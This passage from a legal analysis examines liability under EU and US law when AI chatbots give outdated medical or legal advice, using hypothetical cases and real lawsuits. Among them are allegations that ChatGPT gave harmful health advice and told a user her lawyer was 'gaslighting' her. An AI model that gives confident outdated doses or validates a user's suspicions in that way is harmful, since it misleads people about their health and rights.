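Some evidence suggests that such a duty could help clients and patients. AI tools were more accurate than practising lawyers in the Vals test, and physicians' plans followed recommended care more often after they saw an AI recommendation. But neither result measures how often a tool gives a superseded rule. A court should want that evidence before holding that a competent doctor would have used a particular product, because an assistant that relies only on its training data could make a well-informed doctor's advice worse. Cost also matters, because a small rural practice may be unable to afford a tool that a large hospital uses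 routinely.

A smaller change seems likely to come sooner. Under the American Law Institute's formula, courts compare a doctor with similar providers. As more of those providers can confirm a dose in seconds, a doctor who did not check will find it harder to use lack of time as an excuse, whether the check would have been through AI or the manufacturer's website.

Doctors who use an assistant may also have to explain why they rejected its advice. If the assistant correctly gave the new 5 mg dose and the doctor prescribed 10 mg from memory, the hospital's log would be strong evidence for the patient. Etkin and Joralemon advise doctors to record their reasons for accepting or rejecting a recommendation. For a changed dose, a useful note would name the drug label the doctor checked and its date. The note would also protect a doctor who was right to overrule an outdated assistant.

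## Responsibility when a user relies directly on outdated advice

Many people ask an AI assistant about their health or legal rights without consulting a professional. If one of them acts on an outdated answer and is harmed, the obvious defendant is the company that provides the assistant, which is often its developer. The result depends on what kind of loss the user suffered, whether the law treats the answer as part of a product, and as of what date the law judges that product's safety. Courts will also consider the company's warnings and the user's own conduct.

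Two hypothetical claims show how this works. In both, a developer releases a chatbot in the EU on 15 January 2027.

A woman with poor kidney function takes 10 mg of a blood thinner every day. On 1 March 2027 the manufacturer cuts the recommended dose for patients like her to 5 mg, and her doctor prescribes the lower dose at her next appointment. She suspects a mistake, so on 10 June she asks the chatbot about the dose. It answers "10 mg" from its training data without searching. She takes the old dose and has a serious bleed.

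A tenant in Germany emails the landlord an objection to a notice to move out. A chatbot, using a rule that Germany abandoned at the end of 2024, tells the tenant that only a signed letter counts and that it is now too late to send one. The tenant gives up, spends €2,400 on moving and pays €250 a month more in rent. After a year, the loss is €5,400 (2,400 + 12 × 250).

### Which losses the new EU law covers

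The most important law for the first claim is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it expressly covers software. EU countries must write it into their national laws by 9 December 2026. It applies only to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so no court has yet decided a claim under it.

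An outdated assistant can get even the new directive's start date wrong. Article 2 originally applied the directive to products released "after 9 December 2026", but the 1985 directive it replaces covers only products released before that date, so neither law would have covered a product released on the day itself. The EU corrected the date in May 2026, but copies of the original text are still online.

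Article 6 limits claims to three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
- loss of data that the owner does not use for work

Someone who suffers one of these can also recover the resulting financial losses, so the woman could claim her medical costs and lost wages.

The tenant has lost only money, which lawyers call pure economic loss. According to the directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its articles, such a loss should not trigger liability by itself. The tenant's claim under the directive therefore fails, however obvious the chatbot's mistake. If losing the home had caused a medically recognised depression, the directive might cover that illness, but still not the higher rent.

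The tenant can still try a claim under German law. Under section 675 of the Civil Code, someone who merely gives advice does not have to compensate for harm that results from following it, unless a contract, a wrongful act or another law makes them responsible. A paid subscription is a contract, and German consumer law requires sellers of digital products to provide the updates needed to keep them as promised. A court would have to decide whether the company had promised current tenancy law. The tenant's case would be stronger if the company had advertised up-to-date legal answers than if it had sold a general writing tool.

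American courts also generally keep purely financial losses out of product liability. This affects legal advice more than medical advice, because relying on an outdated legal rule usually causes financial loss rather than physical harm. A client whose lawyer misses Florida's filing deadline can sue for malpractice, but someone who misses it because of a chatbot probably has no product claim. They could sue the company for negligent misrepresentation, or carelessly supplying false information, but many states limit that claim to information supplied for business transactions.

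### Whether an answer is a product or information

The woman's injury is covered, but the company could argue that it gave her information, not a defective product. The EU recital on this point supports her claim by counting AI systems as products, even when they run in the cloud, and treating their developers as manufacturers. But it also supports the company by excluding information, including "the content of digital files, such as media files or e-books".

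The leading European case on information is *KRONE-Verlag*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2021 under the 1985 directive. An Austrian newspaper had recommended putting grated horseradish on the skin for rheumatic pain and leaving it there for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and had a toxic reaction.

The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. It treated the advice as a service separate from the printed paper, which had nothing wrong with it. The reader could still bring a claim under national law if someone had been at fault.

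The chatbot company would argue that "10 mg" is advice too, and would have been just as harmful in a newspaper. The woman would reply that a newspaper only carries words a person has written, whereas the chatbot's software produced this answer. She would say the fault lay in how the product worked, because it answered a question about a dose with an outdated figure and did not search for the current label.

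Her argument seems stronger. If generated answers were mere information, the directive would cover AI systems but exclude most of the harm a chatbot can do. Her argument is weaker when an assistant accurately quotes an old document, because the quotation is much like the content of an e-book. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide which answers count as mere information.

American courts have drawn a similar distinction. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became so ill they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that product liability does not extend to the ideas in a book, partly because the threat of lawsuits could deter people from sharing ideas. It also found that the publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book, had no duty to check its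 accuracy.

Courts have treated the charts that pilots use to land by instruments differently from books. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), a chart showed a full instrument landing system at a West Virginia airport that did not have one, and a plane crashed. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the chart accurately reproduced a dangerous government-issued approach procedure. Appeals courts upheld the liability of the publisher, Jeppesen, in both cases. The *Winter* court compared a chart to a compass and the mushroom guide to a book on how to use a compass. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

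*Brocklesby* is the closest of these cases to outdated advice, because Jeppesen was liable even though it had copied an official source correctly. If a court saw an assistant as a technical tool, the company might be liable for repeating an old drug label. A dose that a patient follows at once resembles a chart more than a long explanation of tenancy law does, but the comparison does not settle the question, because the mushroom hunters also acted on what they read.

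*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida chatbot case, came close to addressing who is responsible when a user relies directly on outdated advice. A mother sued the company, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 a federal judge let the claims for defective design and failure to warn go ahead. Bosman, Park and Robinson report in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* that the ruling concerned defects in the "app rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

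The case settled before the court reached the merits, so the court never found that the product was defective. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question of whether the chatbot was a product as still open. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026), Character.AI and Google reportedly settled with five families in January.

Under the distinction in *Garcia*, a lawsuit by someone harmed by an outdated dose has a better chance of surviving an early motion to dismiss if it challenges the app's design rather than what the chatbot expressed. The person's lawyers therefore have a reason to allege that the app answers dose questions without opening the current label, instead of alleging that the chatbot gave the wrong dose, even though both complaints describe the same event.

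### When the product has to be safe

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. When the chatbot came out in January, 10 mg was still the correct dose. If courts looked only at the release date, the woman would probably lose.

Under Article 7(2)(e), if a manufacturer continues to control a product, courts consider the moment when the product left the manufacturer's control, which includes being able to supply software updates. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it on any day, so it still had control on 10 June, and a court could judge the answer by the dose that applied then. A downloaded model is a harder case because the developer can publish a new version but may be unable to install it.

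Article 7(3) gives the company some protection, since a better product or a later update does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. Suppose that the company had released a model in May that gave the new dose. The woman could not win simply by pointing to that release. She could show instead that the manufacturer had announced the change in March, and that 101 days later the chatbot was still giving doses from memory. (Claimants in California have an advantage here. Its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that juries in strict-liability cases may hear about later improvements.)

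The company would next argue that the defect arose after release, a defence Article 11 generally allows. But Article 11(2)(c), the most important provision for outdated medical advice, removes this defence if the defect is due to "a lack of software updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety" and those updates were within the manufacturer's control.

How far the article reaches is uncertain. The recital on missing updates discusses cybersecurity flaws and says that the directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates. The company could argue that a new dose is medical knowledge, not a safety update. The woman could reply that the article is not limited to cybersecurity and that an old dose makes a health chatbot dangerous. The wording favours her, because recitals help courts interpret the articles but cannot narrow them. A company that does not want to keep doses up to date could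 avoid the risk by having its chatbot refuse to give them from memory.

Article 11 also protects a manufacturer if scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the manufacturer controlled the product. That could protect a company whose assistant gave advice before researchers discovered a drug's danger. It would not protect this company, because the new dose had been public since March.

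### Chatbots released before the start date

The 1985 directive still applies to every chatbot released before 9 December 2026. Under it, a company can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release, with no exception for defects caused by missing updates. It also leaves doubt about whether software sold on its own is a product. Two patients who receive the same wrong dose on the same day could therefore have different rights if one used a chatbot released shortly before that date and the other used one released a few months later.

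An update can bring an older product under the new law if it is a substantial modification. Product safety rules may define what counts as substantial. Where they do not, an update counts only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment. It must also increase the risk, change the nature of the hazard or create a new one.

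| Chatbot | Law that probably applies | Effect on a claim over a dose that changed in March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Released in November 2026 and never updated | 1985 directive | The company can argue that the defect arose after release |
| Released in November 2026, with drug labels refreshed in January 2027 | 1985 directive | Same |
| Released in November 2026, with an unforeseen feature for adjusting doses from January 2027 | 2024 directive | The company cannot use that argument if the defect is due to missing safety updates within its control |
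| Released in January 2027 | 2024 directive | Same |

It is hard to say whether the new directive applies when a company replaces a chatbot's model but keeps its name. If each model is a separate product, the directive covers the replacement. If the product is the chatbot, the company could argue that it had always planned to change models, so the replacement was not a substantial modification. This question will matter for years because the largest chatbots were all on the market before the directive's start date.

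Article 2 of the new directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Someone who runs a model released this way at home may have no manufacturer to sue, although a company that builds the model into a commercial product is responsible for the model's defects.

### What warnings and terms of use can achieve

Suppose the health chatbot's terms include the sentence "We accept no liability for medical answers." Under Article 15, this does not protect the manufacturer from the woman's claim, because a contract cannot limit or exclude the manufacturer's liability to an injured person. Countries that implement the directive cannot cap this liability in their own laws either.

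A notice beside the answer that "AI can make mistakes" can affect a company's liability, because courts consider how a product is presented when they decide what safety people can expect. But under European Union law, a warning alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as by someone who isn't concentrating. A general notice that users see every day and soon ignore would therefore give the company little protection.

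The same reasoning applies to rules about how a chatbot may be used. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. But OpenAI also offers ChatGPT Health, and a company that invites health questions would find it hard to argue that it could not foresee people acting on the answers.

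American law is similar for physical injuries. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement, a disclaimer does not bar a product claim for personal injury, and a warning does not replace a reasonably safe design. A clear warning can still defeat a claim that the company failed to warn. Courts are more willing to enforce terms of use when the loss is only financial. Similarly, under German law, a company's standard terms cannot exclude liability for injuries caused by carelessness, but they can sometimes exclude it for financial losses, unless the carelessness was gross.

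A specific warning would help both the user and the company more. The chatbot could have told the woman that it had not checked the dose since its training cutoff and that she should follow her prescription until she spoke to a pharmacist. She would probably have avoided the bleed, and if she had ignored the warning, the company would have had a much stronger argument that the injury was her own fault.

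### Causation and the user's own fault

The woman has to prove that the defect caused her injury. She must show that she would have taken 5 mg if the chatbot had given the new dose or sent her to the label, and that the lower dose would have prevented the bleed. Her conversation with the chatbot is good evidence because it shows that she asked before deciding what to take.

The company has most of the technical evidence, including the record of whether the chatbot searched. Under Article 9, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the woman has presented a plausible claim. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the woman shows that it is likely, so she does not have to explain how the model came to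 give the old dose. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

Causation would be harder for the tenant to prove, even in a claim under German law. The emailed objection was valid but might not have succeeded. A court would have weighed the hardship of moving against the landlord's reasons for ending the tenancy. If the tenant would probably have had to leave anyway, the chatbot's mistake did not cause most of the €5,400 loss.

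Article 13(2) allows a court to reduce the compensation, or refuse it, if the injured person was also at fault. The woman ignored a new prescription without calling her doctor or pharmacist. If her damages were €80,000 and the court put her share of the fault at 25%, she would receive €60,000. A mistake by someone else would not reduce what the company owes her. If the pharmacist had failed to explain the new dose, the company would still have to pay the €60,000, but it could try to recover part of it from the pharmacist under national law.

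It is debatable whether she deserves any reduction. She noticed an unexpected change and tried to check it, which is what patients should do. She made the mistake of trusting the wrong source, and the chatbot's confident answer encouraged her to.

Users can also contribute to a wrong answer by leaving out important details. ArentFox Schiff describes a 2026 study by the Oxford Internet Institute with more than 1,200 participants. Chatbots diagnosed 94% of cases correctly when researchers gave them the full details, but people using them chose the right course of action less than half the time. If the woman had not mentioned her kidneys, 10 mg might have been the right answer to the question she asked. A court would then have to decide whether a health chatbot should have asked about them.

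### The American lawsuits against OpenAI

Several people have sued OpenAI over advice from ChatGPT, but no court has yet decided whether their allegations are true. In *Winters v. OpenAI*, a former pastor from Florida alleges that ChatGPT's advice nearly killed him. According to his complaint, the chatbot diagnosed him in 2024 with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. It allegedly gave him a recovery plan and repeatedly assured him that symptoms such as dizziness and groin tenderness were not serious. In July 2025 he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung arteries, which his doctors attributed to long immobility from following the advice.

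Scott Winters sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 22 July 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). His eight claims include defective design, failure to warn and practising medicine without a licence. He also alleges that safety disclaimers became less frequent as the conversations went on. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals. The suit is reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*.

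An earlier suit is closer to the blood thinner example because it concerns drugs. In May 2026, the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT "actively recommended" a mixture of substances on the day of the overdose, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). They do not appear to claim that the advice had once been correct.

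California has now brought *Winters* and other cases together before one court in San Francisco. The cases raise common questions of law and fact about GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model (Tech Justice Law Project, *Case Update*). At a hearing in July, the plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits to double to 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). It was still unresolved on 1 December 2026, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*.

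In *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of the San Francisco suits, the parents of a 16-year-old boy allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. OpenAI answered that the boy's misuse of the platform caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). A company could make the same argument against someone who used a chatbot for medical advice in violation of its terms.

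The main case about legal advice is *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, in a federal court in Illinois. The plaintiff is an insurer that had to respond to court filings by a ChatGPT user, Graciela Dela Torre. She settled a disability claim in January 2024, and her lawyer later told her that she could not reopen it. She allegedly uploaded his messages to ChatGPT and asked whether he had been "gaslighting" her. ChatGPT allegedly said that he had, and she dismissed her lawyers and used it to write dozens of filings.

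Nippon Life's complaint (2026) accuses OpenAI of interference with a settlement, unlicensed practice of law and abuse of process. *Designed to Cross* (2026), a Stanford Law School article, reports that the insurer wants $10.3 million and argues that the failure lay in the product's design, not in its accuracy or disclaimers. The same argument could help a user who received an outdated rule, because it would focus on why the assistant gave individual legal advice without checking the law.

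OpenAI replied that the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever". In May it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and cannot practise law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). It also argued that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent that some of the claims require. Nippon answered that OpenAI is responsible for its tool.

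Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, sees a contradiction in OpenAI's position because the company also told the court that ChatGPT is a helpful tool that "advances access to justice" for people who represent themselves. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

A ruling against OpenAI could also help users who have lost only money. In *Biakanja v. Irving* (1958), a notary who was not a lawyer had drafted an invalid will. The California Supreme Court upheld a judgment requiring him to compensate the dead man's sister for the part of the inheritance she had lost. If a court found that a chatbot company was practising law, a user who missed a deadline because of the chatbot's mistake could argue that the company owed them compensation too.

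No judgment in these cases has depended on a training cutoff. *Garcia* settled, and the suits against OpenAI mostly concern advice that the plaintiffs say was wrong from the start. Mondaq reports that courts have not adopted a general theory of what chatbot companies owe their users or of what makes a chatbot defective. Predictions about liability for outdated advice must therefore rely on older cases about books and charts.

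### Whether developers or users should bear the loss

The best argument for making developers pay is that they can prevent the harm more cheaply than users can. The woman could not have known that the chatbot's figure came from old training data, while the company could have connected the chatbot to current drug labels for everyone at once. Unlike a single patient, a company can also spread the cost of injuries across all its users.

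Suppose a chatbot answers 100 million questions about doses a year, and one in a million leads to an injury from an outdated dose, with average damages of €80,000. The 100 injuries would cost €8 million, or 8 cents per question. A search costs about one cent. If searching prevented 70% of the injuries, a company that had to pay for them would save 5.6 cents in damages per question, so it would have a good reason to search. If users bore the loss, the company would save a cent per question by not searching.

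One argument for leaving the loss with users is that they were warned. Someone who reads that a chatbot can be wrong about medicine, and has a pharmacist's phone number on the package, can avoid the harm with one call. Many people also use these services for free. A company that faced large claims might stop answering medical questions, and its users might then rely on web pages that are no more current. The *Winter* court was similarly concerned about how liability would affect people who publish useful information.

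These concerns are weaker for a changed dose than for medical questions in general. A company can keep its assistant from giving doses from memory and still let it explain what a drug does, and Article 13(2) already allows courts to reduce careless users' compensation. A warning is also a poor excuse for skipping such an easy search.

For purely financial losses, the case for liability without fault is weaker. One outdated tax or tenancy rule could affect thousands of people, and the losses would be hard to predict or insure. But a complete exemption would leave developers with little reason to keep legal answers current. A reasonable compromise would make a company pay for these losses if it invited legal questions and carelessly failed to check for a change the government had already published. The German tenant would then have a good claim, because the new rule had been in force for two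 years when the chatbot came out.
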